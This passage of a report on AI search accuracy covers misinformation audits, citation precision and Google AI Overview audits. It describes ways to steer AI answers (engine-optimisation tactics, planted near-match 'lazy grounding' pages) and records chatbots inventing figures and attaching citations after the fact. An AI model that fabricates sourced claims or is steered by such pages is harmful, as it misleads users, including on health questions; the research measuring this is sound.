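| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The chatbots both repeated and debunked more false claims in August 2025 than a year earlier. NewsGuard's (2025) broader failure rate, which counts non-responses as well as false answers, fell from 49% to 35%. Whether the chatbots got better or worse therefore depends on how bad it is to decline a question. Among the questions they answered, the share of false answers rose from about 26% to 35%.

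Even that rise may be due largely to the choice of claims. The rate of false answers rose by 15 percentage points between July and August 2025, almost as much as over the whole year. NewsGuard uses claims circulating at the time, and it thought July's result looked good partly because there was less breaking news. Each round has ten claims, so each claim accounts for a tenth of the prompts.

Results for individual chatbots are based on even less data. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that Inflection's chatbot had the highest rate of false answers in August 2025, at 57%, followed by Perplexity at 47%. Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17%, but that is an increase of only three false answers, from two to five out of 30.

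NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard tested the same 11 in May, again with ten claims, but its announcement of that round, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026), gives no overall rate. The January rate was higher than July 2025's but lower than August 2025's, so it doesn't establish a trend. A third of the prompts deliberately seek misinformation, so the rate also doesn't measure how often ordinary questions get false answers.

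NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results, since it licenses its data to technology companies as a remedy. In December 2025 it announced that two of its datasets had "completely eliminated" false claims from a model's answers to 30 prompts about Russian propaganda, while the ten leading chatbots repeated the claims 20% of the time. One dataset removed unreliable publishers, and the other supplied NewsGuard's debunks of claims it had catalogued. The test therefore shows that a model can repeat a correction it has been given, but not how it would handle a falsehood that NewsGuard had not yet catalogued.

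### Chatbots compared with ordinary search

A chatbot's error rate is more informative when compared with that of the tool it replaces. In the summer of 2026, the US broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard to compare six chatbots with four search engines. NewsGuard researchers wrote 30 questions based on false narratives that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives the counts.

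The chatbots debunked the narratives in about three quarters of the 180 responses and failed to challenge them in 12, or 6.7%. The rest, a little under a fifth, fell somewhere in between. For ordinary search, NPR counted a failure when the relevant links on the first page offered only false information, which happened on 18 of 120 pages, or 15%.

One question was why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot identified the false assumption, and Gemini traced the claim to a Russian disinformation campaign. Meta AI did worse on a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France. It attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine.

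NPR's rule for links is lenient, since a page of results passes if it includes one relevant link that does not mislead, even if the user clicks on another. The chatbots still failed less often, so the comparison probably isn't biased in their favor. A chatbot can also find a correction that the user would miss. Mike Caulfield, a researcher of digital literacy at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that he often starts with chatbots or AI Mode on unfamiliar subjects, partly because they can find debunks written in other languages.

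NPR collected 62 of the AI summaries that appear above search results. Most debunked the false narrative, but they failed more often than the ordinary results below them. The products differed widely. Google showed an AI Overview for 27 of the 30 questions, and most of these were accurate. Bing summarised its results for fewer than half of the questions, and its summaries usually failed to correct the falsehood. DuckDuckGo's record fell between the two.

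Google objected to the method, saying that many of the responses marked as failures still gave useful context and links, and that the questions were "rare" and did not represent normal use. The second objection would be fair if NPR were estimating how often people encounter propaganda in AI search, but it was testing what happens when someone asks about it. Microsoft said that it encourages users to check the sources and that its AI responses are grounded in search results, but grounding offers little protection when those results are false.

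The 6.7% failure rate is not comparable to the 28% in NewsGuard's January audit. NPR counted an answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the narrative, whereas NewsGuard also counts false claims that come with a caution. NewsGuard also tests more chatbots, and its prompts include deliberate attempts to produce misinformation.

### AI-generated pages

Language models now write many of the pages that AI search cites. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, submitted 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from users of earlier AI systems. The four services cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers extracted the text of 19,154 of them. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified 3,056 of these, or about 16%, as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated.

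| Service | Pages that Pangram marked as AI-generated, as a share of all the pages the service cited |
|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The 16% figure depends on one detector, Pangram, and is probably too low. Pangram correctly identified all 200 human-written texts in a preliminary test, so it seems to raise few false alarms. But when Allaham and Diakopoulos gave it 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, it missed 31.4% of them. If it missed the same share of the cited pages, the true figure would be about 23%. However, they could not confirm that all 105 articles were AI-generated, and about a quarter of the cited pages were not tested.

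The audit did not check whether the AI-generated pages were accurate. Such a page may contain another model's hallucination, which AI search would then present as a sourced fact. The 25 most-cited sites supplied only 2.9% of these pages and the rest came from more than 1,700 other sites, so blocking a short list of sites would remove few of them.

### Pages written to be cited

Companies have a commercial reason to influence AI answers, and an industry now advises them on how to do it. This work is usually called generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation. Some of it is harmless, such as stating a product's price clearly, but some is misleading. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention brands that publish AI-generated lists of the best products in a category and put themselves first. A model that summarises such a list accurately is still repeating an advertisement.

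Consultants often claim that optimisation can raise a page's visibility by "up to 40%". *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, traces the number to an experiment with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model. The experimenters gave the model the top five Google results for a query, rewrote one of them and measured how much of the answer the model attributed to it, with more weight for text near the beginning. Adding quotations raised the page's average share from 19.3% to 27.2%, a relative gain of about 41%. Repeating keywords, an old trick for ordinary search engines, lowered the share to 17.7%.

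The experiment therefore measured what happens after a page reaches the model, not whether a search system would find the page or whether it would lead to clicks or sales. The five pages' shares always add up to 100%, so a page can gain share only if others lose it. When pages added citations to other sources, the fifth-ranked page gained 115.1% while the first-ranked page lost 30.3%.

Across the later research, Martinez finds that relevance to the question and a position near the start of the context have the most reproducible effects. General writing tricks transfer poorly between settings, and some rewrites that get a page cited more often also make it harder to retrieve. None of the 45 studies shows a stable, lasting effect across platforms on whether AI search finds a page.

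The original experiment did not require the added material to be true, which is worrying for users because an invented statistic might work as well as a real one. Optimisation and hidden commands both change the text that the model reads, but optimisation is meant to make a page look like the best evidence, while hidden commands give the model instructions.

### True evidence for a different question

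A page can mislead a model without containing anything false. At the 2017 Academy Awards, the presenters initially announced the wrong winner for Best Picture. A model looking for the official winner may copy the wrong title from an accurate page about the film they first announced. *Lazy Grounding* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses its title as the name for this mistake, in which a model answers the user's question with true evidence for a nearby one.

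To measure it, they took 100 questions from each of four benchmarks and rewrote each one so that it looked similar but had a different answer. They then wrote documents that correctly answered the rewritten question, added them to the search results, and asked the original question. Three models served as search agents, which can search and open pages repeatedly before answering. These are the results on XBench, a benchmark of difficult search questions:

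| Model | Accuracy with normal results | Accuracy with the added documents | Gave the nearby question's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 69.3% | 52.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.0% | 52.7% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3% | 71.0% | 7.7% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 percentage points across all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest fall was 17.3 points, for Tongyi on XBench. Tongyi's normal accuracy was close to Gemini's, so a good score on an ordinary benchmark does not guarantee resistance to this kind of error. The researchers inspected 100 runs each from Tongyi and Gemini. Snippets from the added documents appeared in all of these runs, but Tongyi opened at least one of the documents in 74 runs and Gemini in only two.

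The added documents sometimes caused a different error. When asked for a compound's identification number in the chemical database PubChem, Tongyi correctly interpreted the figure in the added document, 325.8, as a molecular weight. It then searched for a compound with that weight and returned the identification number of the wrong compound. In other cases, the extra facts were useful clues, and Gemini's accuracy on the BrowseComp+ benchmark rose from 43.0% to 52.3%.

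Zhang and colleagues suggest that a seller could exploit the weakness with a product page that closely matches a common request but fails one of its conditions. In the lawn example, that might be a page about a herbicide that kills crabgrass, written to match searches for one that is safe around dogs. Fact-checking wouldn't catch the page, because everything on it would be accurate. The experiment doesn't show how easily a seller could do this, because the researchers did not publish their documents on the web, where a page would have to compete with others for its search ranking.

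As a simple defence, they also told GPT-5 mini to keep the question's exact conditions in view and to state what each piece of evidence supported before using it. On XBench, this reduced the share of answers taken from the nearby question from 20.7% to 14.3%. Accuracy with the added documents rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%.

<!-- Note to editor: S5 (the NPR story) is not used. The researcher's note records that the tool marked the npr.org original "not to be used" and barred looking for it elsewhere. The NPR test is told from S1 instead, so the full three-question coding scheme and the count of 15 narratives are missing. -->

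## Invented summaries and citations that do not support them

A model can also misreport a page that is accurate and answers the user's question. It may change a number, put it under the wrong heading, add a detail, drop a condition or combine pages about different things. The journalism professor Nick Diakopoulos found that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had given the wrong date for a train derailment in Ohio, 9 February 2023 instead of 3 February (summarised in Willison, 2023).

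### Bing's summary of Gap's results

Microsoft had its Bing chatbot summarise the third-quarter results of the clothing company Gap in a demonstration in February 2023. Dmitri Brereton, an independent AI researcher, compared the summary with Gap's report in a blog post, now in the AI Incident Database as *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023). Gordon (2023) covered the findings in Fortune on 15 February.

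The table compares Bing's figures with those of Gap Inc. (2022). Adjusted figures leave out one-off items, such as a $53 million write-down on the Yeezy Gap line. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

| Item | Bing's summary | Gap's report |
|---|---|---|
| Net sales | $4.04 billion, up 2% | $4.04 billion, up 2% |
| Adjusted gross margin | 37.4% | 38.7% (37.4% before adjustment) |
| Fall in merchandise margin | 370 basis points | 370 adjusted, 480 before adjustment |
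| Adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% (4.6% before adjustment) |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 ($0.77 before adjustment) |
| Sales outlook | Full-year growth in the low double digits | A possible mid-single-digit fall in the fourth quarter |
| Outlook for earnings per share | $1.60 to $1.75 | None |

Bing got the sales figures right, in almost the same words as the report. The gross margin it gave was a real figure with the wrong label, and 5.9% and $0.42 appear nowhere in the report. Bing also described the operating margin as adjusted for "restructuring costs", but Gap had excluded the write-down and a gain from selling a distribution centre.

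Bing's earnings outlook may have come from an older document. It matches Gap's May 2021 forecast of adjusted earnings of $1.60 to $1.75 per share for that year (Gap Inc., 2021). The match does not prove that Bing used that forecast, and Bing's operating margin outlook of about 7% differs from the 6% Gap gave then.

Bing then compared Gap with the sportswear company Lululemon. It gave the correct cash and inventory figures for Lululemon but the wrong ones for Gap, and it gave Lululemon's gross margin as 58.7% instead of 55.9%. A user could not tell from the comparison which figures were correct.

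People make similar mistakes. Brereton wrote that the adjusted merchandise margin fell by 480 basis points, but that is the unadjusted figure. The adjusted figure is 370, as Bing reported. Brereton also left out that Gap's sales outlook covered only the fourth quarter.

In another part of the demonstration, Bing listed weak suction, noise and a short 16-foot cord as drawbacks of a handheld pet vacuum, citing an article from the home-improvement channel HGTV that mentioned none of them. The vacuum recommended in the article has no cord. A corded version has the same name, so Bing probably mixed up the two. Microsoft told Business Insider that it had analysed Brereton's findings to improve the product.

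### Errors from merging sources

Models now make few mistakes when summarising a single page, but combining several pages is harder. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-source deep research systems, which search the web many times and write long reports with citations. In these systems, one AI agent, the searcher, condenses the pages and passes the results to a researcher agent, which turns them into notes for an orchestrator agent to assemble into the report.

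The team ran 20 research requests through each system and checked samples of each agent's sentences against the text it had received. They counted both content that this text did not support and faulty citations as mistakes.

| System and task | Samples with a mistake |
|---|---|
| MS-Agent: summarising one page | 0.9% |
| AI-Q: extracting a passage from one page | 3.8% |
| TrajectoryKit: summarising one page | 14.9% |
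| AI-Q: summarising all the pages from one search | 62.0% |
| AI-Q: writing the researcher's notes | 70.8% |

Merging is probably not the only cause of the higher rates. AI-Q used a small model for its researcher, and Hirsch and colleagues did not test the same model in every role. TrajectoryKit ran a small model throughout, and its orchestrator often invented precise statistics and cited sources that did not contain them.

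A claim can also lose its source when one agent passes it to another. In AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the citation errors in the final reports. About 70% of these errors were missing or incomplete citations or uses of uncited notes, and the rest were unsupported content. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes, which readers could not open.

### Citations attached after the fact

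A model may answer from its training and then cite whichever page looks closest to its answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the search returns a page naming Berlin as the capital and another about Berlin's nightlife. A model that already knows the answer might cite the nightlife page because it contains the word "Berlin".

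The model might also cite a page that supports its statement without having used that page. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if it supports the statement, and faithful if it also influenced what the model wrote. A user can open the page to check that it supports the statement, but cannot see whether the model used it.

To look for post-rationalisation, researchers added short phrases from a model's answers to other pages and asked the same questions again. They tested Command R+, which its developer had trained to write cited answers. When they added a phrase to a relevant page that the model had not cited before, the model cited that page in 57% of the cases where the original statement reappeared.

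Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a similar test on the smaller model Qwen2.5-7B and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then copied four words of its answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though it still had the Ledger article.

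The planted words moved the citation for 9.1% to 14.8% of statements on three Wikipedia-based question sets, but only 2.9% on a set based on other web pages, so the problem may be rarer in AI search than the Wikipedia results suggest. However, the test detects only citations that a few copied words can move, so it could miss other unfaithful ones.

Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other developers had built from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None produced clearly more faithful citations than the original model, and the experiment was large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points.

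### Calculating citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, wrote formulas for citation recall and precision that settle which statements count and how to treat partial support:

citation recall = statements fully supported by their citations / statements that need a citation

citation precision = (F + P) / N

- F is the number of citations that fully support their statement on their own.
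- P is the number of citations that support part of their statement, counted only if the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone.
- N is the total number of citations.

Under these rules, nearly every statement about the outside world needs a citation, even an obvious one. The main exceptions are the system's statements about itself and its questions to the user.

Take an invented answer about crabgrass with four statements and five citations:

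| Statement | Citations | What the cited pages support | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crabgrass is an annual weed. | 1 | Page 1 supports the whole statement | Yes |
| Pre-emergent herbicide stops its seeds from sprouting and works best in early spring. | 2, 3 | Page 2 supports the effect and page 3 the timing | Yes |
| Mowing high and watering deeply help to keep it out. | 4, 5 | Page 4 supports only the mowing, and page 5 reviews garden hoses | No |
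| Bare patches fill in within a month. | None | Nothing | No |

Two of the four statements have full support, so citation recall is 2/4, or 50%. Citation 1 counts towards F, and citations 2 and 3 count towards P. Citation 4 does not count because the watering advice still has no support. Precision is therefore (1 + 2)/5, or 60%.

Precision depends on the rule for partial support. The automatic judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) accepts a citation if the page supports "some key points" of the statement. Under that rule, citation 4 would pass and precision would rise to 80%. If each page had to support the whole statement by itself, only citation 1 would pass and precision would fall to 20%.

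A service could raise its recall by citing dozens of pages for every sentence, but its precision would fall because most of those links would be useless. Providing citations only for its safest sentence could raise precision but would leave the rest of the answer without support.

### Four search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues used these measures to test Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat in February and March 2023. They sent each service 1,450 queries, which included past Google searches, questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam. Human annotators judged the citations and rated how useful each answer seemed, from 1 to 5.

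| Service | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

YouChat lowered the average recall, which was 65% for the other three systems. NeevaAI declined to answer 22.7% of the queries, whereas the others answered almost all of them. Recall was also higher for Google queries with a short answer on Wikipedia (63.4%) than for the Oxford essay questions (44.3%), which web pages seldom answer directly.

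The services with more precise citations tended to seem less useful, with a correlation of −0.96. The four averages in the table reproduce this figure, so it rests on only four data points. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains the pattern, because copied text almost always matches its source but may not answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution and cited them accurately, but they did not address the question.

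These results describe early products and are weak evidence about the same companies' services today. The most important finding for users is probably that people rated the answers highly even though almost half of the statements lacked full support.

### The Tow Center's test of eight tools

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a test of a narrower task, identifying a news article from an excerpt. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers. In February 2025, they gave eight AI search tools an excerpt from each article and asked for its headline, publisher, date and web address. They marked the 1,600 answers on whether the article, publisher and address were correct.

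The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, but it signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers and never declined to answer. Copilot declined more questions than it answered.

Many links also failed. Grok 3 gave citations that led to error pages for 154 of the 200 prompts, sometimes even when it had identified the right article. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates citations to pages that do not exist from citations to real pages that do not support the claim. Users can discover that a page is missing by clicking the link, but they have to read a real page to discover that it does not support the claim.

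The 60% figure comes from asking chatbots to trace quotations, which most people do not do, so it is not a general error rate for AI search. The Tow Center also ran each query only once. Some of the publishers had blocked the tools' web crawlers, and the right response was then often to decline. The test therefore measured whether the tools declined when they could not find an article, as well as whether they could find it.

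In July 2026, people disputed whether to keep repeating the figure, because the models had changed and the test had no human baseline. The test did include a comparison with ordinary search, since the researchers used only excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results. But this selection guaranteed Google's success, so the test cannot show how much better Google is at the task in general.

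### How automatic claim checking works

Human checking is slow. Liu and colleagues' annotators took about four minutes for each answer with citations. Automatic checkers split an answer into claims, match each claim to its links, fetch the linked pages, and use a language model to judge whether each page supports its claim.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, used this method to check research reports written by 14 models. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims. All of these models now have successors.

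The same study suggests that more searching can make citations worse. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches or page visits, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and were on topic. Onweller and colleagues think the models mixed up facts from different pages as the amount of text grew, which fits the errors that Hirsch and colleagues found in merged notes.

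Other tests give higher figures. On a benchmark that supplied some of Onweller and colleagues' questions, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites earlier results that range from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The models were different, but so were the checkers, and each step of a check can introduce errors:

- **Splitting and matching.** Onweller and colleagues' software applies a link at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. If the model meant the link only for the last sentence, the others may count as unsupported. The software also judges each link separately, so it would probably fail both citations for the herbicide sentence in the crabgrass example.
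- **Fetching the page.** The page may have changed, or it may block automated visitors. Hirsch and colleagues avoided this problem by saving the text that the research system had read. An outside auditor usually cannot do that.
- **Judging support.** Hirsch and colleagues compared their automatic judge with people on 50 sentences. It chose the same label 76% of the time, from options that included several kinds of citation fault. The people also disagreed with one another on some sentences.

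An error rate of this size may be acceptable for comparing systems, provided that the checker's errors do not favor any of them. It is a bigger problem when the checker is used to decide whether a particular sentence is safe to show.

### Checking an answer before the user sees it

A service could run a checker on its draft and delete or rewrite the claims that fail. Suppose a draft contains 100 claims and 11 are unsupported, the rate Xu and colleagues found in Google's AI Overviews. Suppose the checker catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejects 10% of the supported ones. Deleting everything it rejects would leave about 80 supported claims and two unsupported ones. The unsupported share would fall from 11% to 2.7%, but the user would lose about nine supported claims.

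Those accuracy figures are invented, and there is little direct evidence. Onweller and colleagues and Hirsch and colleagues both checked finished reports, so neither group measured the effect of checking before display. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that future work could feed the checker's verdicts back to the system. Rewriting a doubtful claim may be riskier than deleting it, because a model that has to satisfy a checker could keep the claim and look for a page that seems to match it.

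Hirsch and colleagues tested two ways to prevent errors while AI-Q was writing. In one, they told the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. In the other, they gave it passages from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes. On 50 research requests, each method raised citation recall from 64.5% to about 70%. Precision rose from 87.6% to 91.0% with the instruction and to 94.1% with the original passages, and the quality of the reports barely changed. The standard errors for recall were three to four points, so that gain could be partly due to chance. Still, both changes are simple, and the second avoids a step that often introduced mistakes.

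### Supported claims that omit who made them

An answer whose citations support it can still mislead by leaving out a fact about its source. *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that recommends a product based on a paid affiliate's review. The review recommends the product, so the citation is correct, but a user who thinks the reviewer is independent will give the review too much weight.

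Their proposed audit asks four questions. Does the source have a relationship with the subject (I)? Does the answer adopt the source's claim (A)? Does the relationship affect how a reader should interpret the claim (M)? Does the answer disclose it (D)? With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the audit finds an omission when:

I × A × M × (1 − D) = 1

A company's own page can be an acceptable source. For example, an answer can take a mower's weight from the manufacturer's specifications if it makes the origin clear. If it repeats the manufacturer's claim that the mower is the best on the market, it should attribute that claim to the manufacturer. The same applies to lists in which companies rank their own products first.

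If the answer to any of the four questions is unknown, the audit leaves the case unresolved instead of treating the source as independent. Zhou and colleagues showed that their software applied this rule correctly to all 81 combinations of yes, no and unknown. They used made-up records, so the test does not show how often AI search omits such relationships or whether the software could recognise them on real pages. An auditor may need ownership records or sponsorship notices from outside the cited passage to find these relationships.

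## What audits of accuracy and sourcing find

Three audits in 2026 measured how often the pages cited in Google's AI Overviews supported the claims in them. The results were 67% for trivia questions in February, 89% for trending searches in March and April, and about 57% for health questions in September. Differences in the questions explain only part of this spread, because the three teams also gave their judges different text and applied different rules. In 2025, a group of public broadcasters rated whole chatbot answers about the news and found a significant fault in 45% of them.

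### Correct answers with unsupported claims

At the request of The New York Times, the AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of just over 4,000 difficult factual questions with known answers. The newspaper's April 2026 article, also published in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, gives results for two rounds of 4,326 searches, one in October 2025 and one in February 2026. Between the rounds, Google upgraded the model behind AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

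Software entered each question into Google, saved the overview and collected the passages it linked to. GPT-5 compared the overview with the known answer, and Oumi's model, HallOumi++, checked every claim against the passages.

| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overviews with the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
| Correct overviews with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Overviews both correct and fully supported | about 54% | about 40% |

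The last row is the share of correct overviews multiplied by the share of those without an unsupported claim, which gives 0.85 × 0.63 ≈ 0.54 for October and 0.91 × 0.44 ≈ 0.40 for February. Oumi reports 39% for February, a difference probably due to rounding. Overviews therefore became more accurate but harder to check.

GPT-5 checked only the fact that the question asked for, while HallOumi++ checked every claim in the overview. An overview could therefore give the right year, add an unsupported detail, and count as correct but not fully supported. Longer overviews also have more chances to fail the HallOumi++ check. The upgrade may have made overviews longer rather than less faithful to their sources, but Oumi does not report how long they were in each round.

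Some of the wrong answers came from poor sources and others from misreading good ones. Google gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. Of the three pages Google linked to, a Facebook post had no date, a travel blog was inexact, and Wikipedia gave both years. For a question about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, the overview linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's list of members, which includes Ma, but stated there was no record of his induction.

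Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. Wrong answers in the benchmark are unlikely to explain most of the errors. Google prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own fact-checked selection of about a quarter of the questions, but Oumi points out that each Gemini model's scores on the two sets are within about 3 percentage points. A 3-point difference would still be a third of February's 9% error rate.

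The second complaint is stronger. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, and each has one short answer, but many real questions have no single short answer. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) labelled 3,077 information-seeking questions that people had put to chatbots, mostly on subjects such as health, money and law. About 62% called for comparison, advice or judgement rather than a single checkable fact. A SimpleQA score is little guide to how well a model answers those questions, and it could understate the model's accuracy on easy lookups.

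### The text that the judge reads

HallOumi++ received only the title and address of each cited page and the passage that the link highlighted. A claim counted as unsupported if its support was elsewhere on the page. Oumi also dropped every question for which it could not find all the highlighted passages, and it does not report how many questions were left.

Xu and colleagues gave their judge, the model Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, much more to work with. It read the full text of most of the cited pages, and a claim passed if at least one of them supported it and none contradicted it. These are its verdicts on 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews:

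| Verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| A cited page supports the claim directly | 84.6% |
| A cited page supports it in broader or vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| The cited pages disagree with one another | 1.4% |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that the study counts as unsupported. The judge found a contradiction or conflict for 4.1% of all claims and found nothing on the other 7.0%. Some of those 7.0% may have had support that the judge could not see, because the researchers did not collect pages from Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and similar platforms, which received 14.2% of the overviews' links. If such pages supported every contradicted or unmentioned claim in the overviews that linked to them, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. That assumption is very generous, so the true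 figure for this sample probably lies between the two.

Claims can also fail because the cited page has changed. Only 48% of the claims about climate passed, because most of these searches were for weather forecasts, which had changed by the time the software fetched the cited page hours or days later. Google may have taken the original temperatures from its own weather data and reported them correctly.

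An unsupported claim may therefore come from text outside the highlighted passage, a source that Google does not show, or facts learned in training, rather than from the model's invention. Either way, a user who follows the links can't confirm the claim.

### From claims to whole answers

Even when a small share of claims are unsupported, a large share of answers can contain at least one. If each claim is supported with probability p, independently of the others, then all n claims in an answer are supported with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.89, that is 63% for an answer with four claims, 39% for eight and 22% for 13.

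The overviews that Xu and colleagues checked averaged about 13 claims, and 41.9% of the overviews were fully supported, almost twice the share the formula predicts. One reason is that unsupported claims were concentrated in some overviews. In 205 overviews, fewer than half of the claims were supported, and in 64 of those none were, while thousands of others had no unsupported claims. Another reason is that overviews ranged from 1 to 64 claims, and shorter ones are more likely to be fully supported.

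Both "89% of claims are supported" and "58% of overviews contain an unsupported claim" accurately describe these results. The 42% of overviews that were fully supported is close to the 44% of correct overviews in Oumi's study, although the two studies differ by 22 points in the share of claims supported. The agreement may be a coincidence, since answers to trivia questions are probably shorter.

### Credible sources and supported claims

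Xu and colleagues also scored the credibility of the cited sites from 0 to 1, using a published index that combines several sets of ratings. Whether overviews cited better sites than ordinary search depended on how many ordinary results they included in the comparison:

| Ordinary results compared | Overview's sites | Ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
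| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The sites cited in the overviews look much more credible than those on the whole first page because half of the links on that page led to social media and other user-posted content. The top few results came from sites at least as credible as those in the overviews. The index had no score for about 40% of the overviews' links and half of the ordinary ones. Another index, based on how news sites link to each other, showed no clear difference.

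The study found that the quality of an overview's sources was largely independent of the share of its claims those sources supported, so a filter that admitted only reputable sites would leave most unsupported claims in place. In the Yo-Yo Ma case, likewise, the model had the best possible source and still got the answer wrong.

### Health questions

In the most recent of these audits, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent 3,611 health questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test for which doctors wrote a separate marking scheme for each question. Google showed an overview for 96.4% of them, compared with 26.6% of the trending health searches that Xu and colleagues ran in the spring. HealthBench questions are much longer than ordinary searches, with a median of 31 words, and longer searches are more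 likely to produce an overview.

The overviews contained 24,060 statements. About a fifth were factual claims with no citation. Others were headings, or statements that cited pages the researchers could not read. That left 12,175 statements to check. HallOumi, an earlier relative of Oumi's judge, found support for 47.1% of them. After correcting for the judge's known mistakes, the researchers estimated that 56.7% were supported. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

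Xu and colleagues found a far higher rate for health, 94.8%, but based on only 74 overviews. Question length probably explains little of the gap, since Agnoli and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their analysis on single questions of 44 words or fewer. The support rate was also only 6 points higher for the simplest questions than for the most complex ones. The choice of judge and the rule about which pages count probably matter more.

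To measure accuracy, GPT-4.1 graded each overview against the doctors' marking scheme. Each scheme gives points for things that a good answer should include and deducts points for specific errors:

score = points for all criteria that the answer meets / total of the positive points

Suppose a scoring scheme awards 7 points for one piece of advice and 5 for another, and deducts 8 for recommending a double dose of a drug. An answer that gives the first piece of advice, omits the second and recommends the double dose scores (7 − 8)/12, or about −8%.

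The overviews scored 54.2% for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Missing content accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, and false statements for only 11%, or about 5 of the 45.8 points lost. The HealthBench scoring schemes were designed for chatbot answers, which are somewhat longer than overviews, so the completeness score may be harsh.

The measured rate of harmful errors also depends on how specific the check is. For 861 questions, the scheme checked only whether the answer was free of factual errors, and 93.4% of overviews passed. For 2,065 questions, doctors had named a particular false or dangerous claim to avoid, such as testing a patient's blood every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Such claims appeared in 22.2% of the overviews for these questions, or about 458, which is 13% of all overviews graded. Graders are more likely to find an error when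 told what to look for, so the 93.4% pass rate is probably too high. The 22.2% error rate may be higher than the rate for health searches in general, because doctors may have named the mistakes they thought most likely.

Overviews recommended care with the right urgency in 94.9% of 413 emergency cases. However, 17.6% of overviews on questions the researchers classed as high-risk cited no source, compared with 6.4% on low-risk questions. The difference was smaller for short questions.

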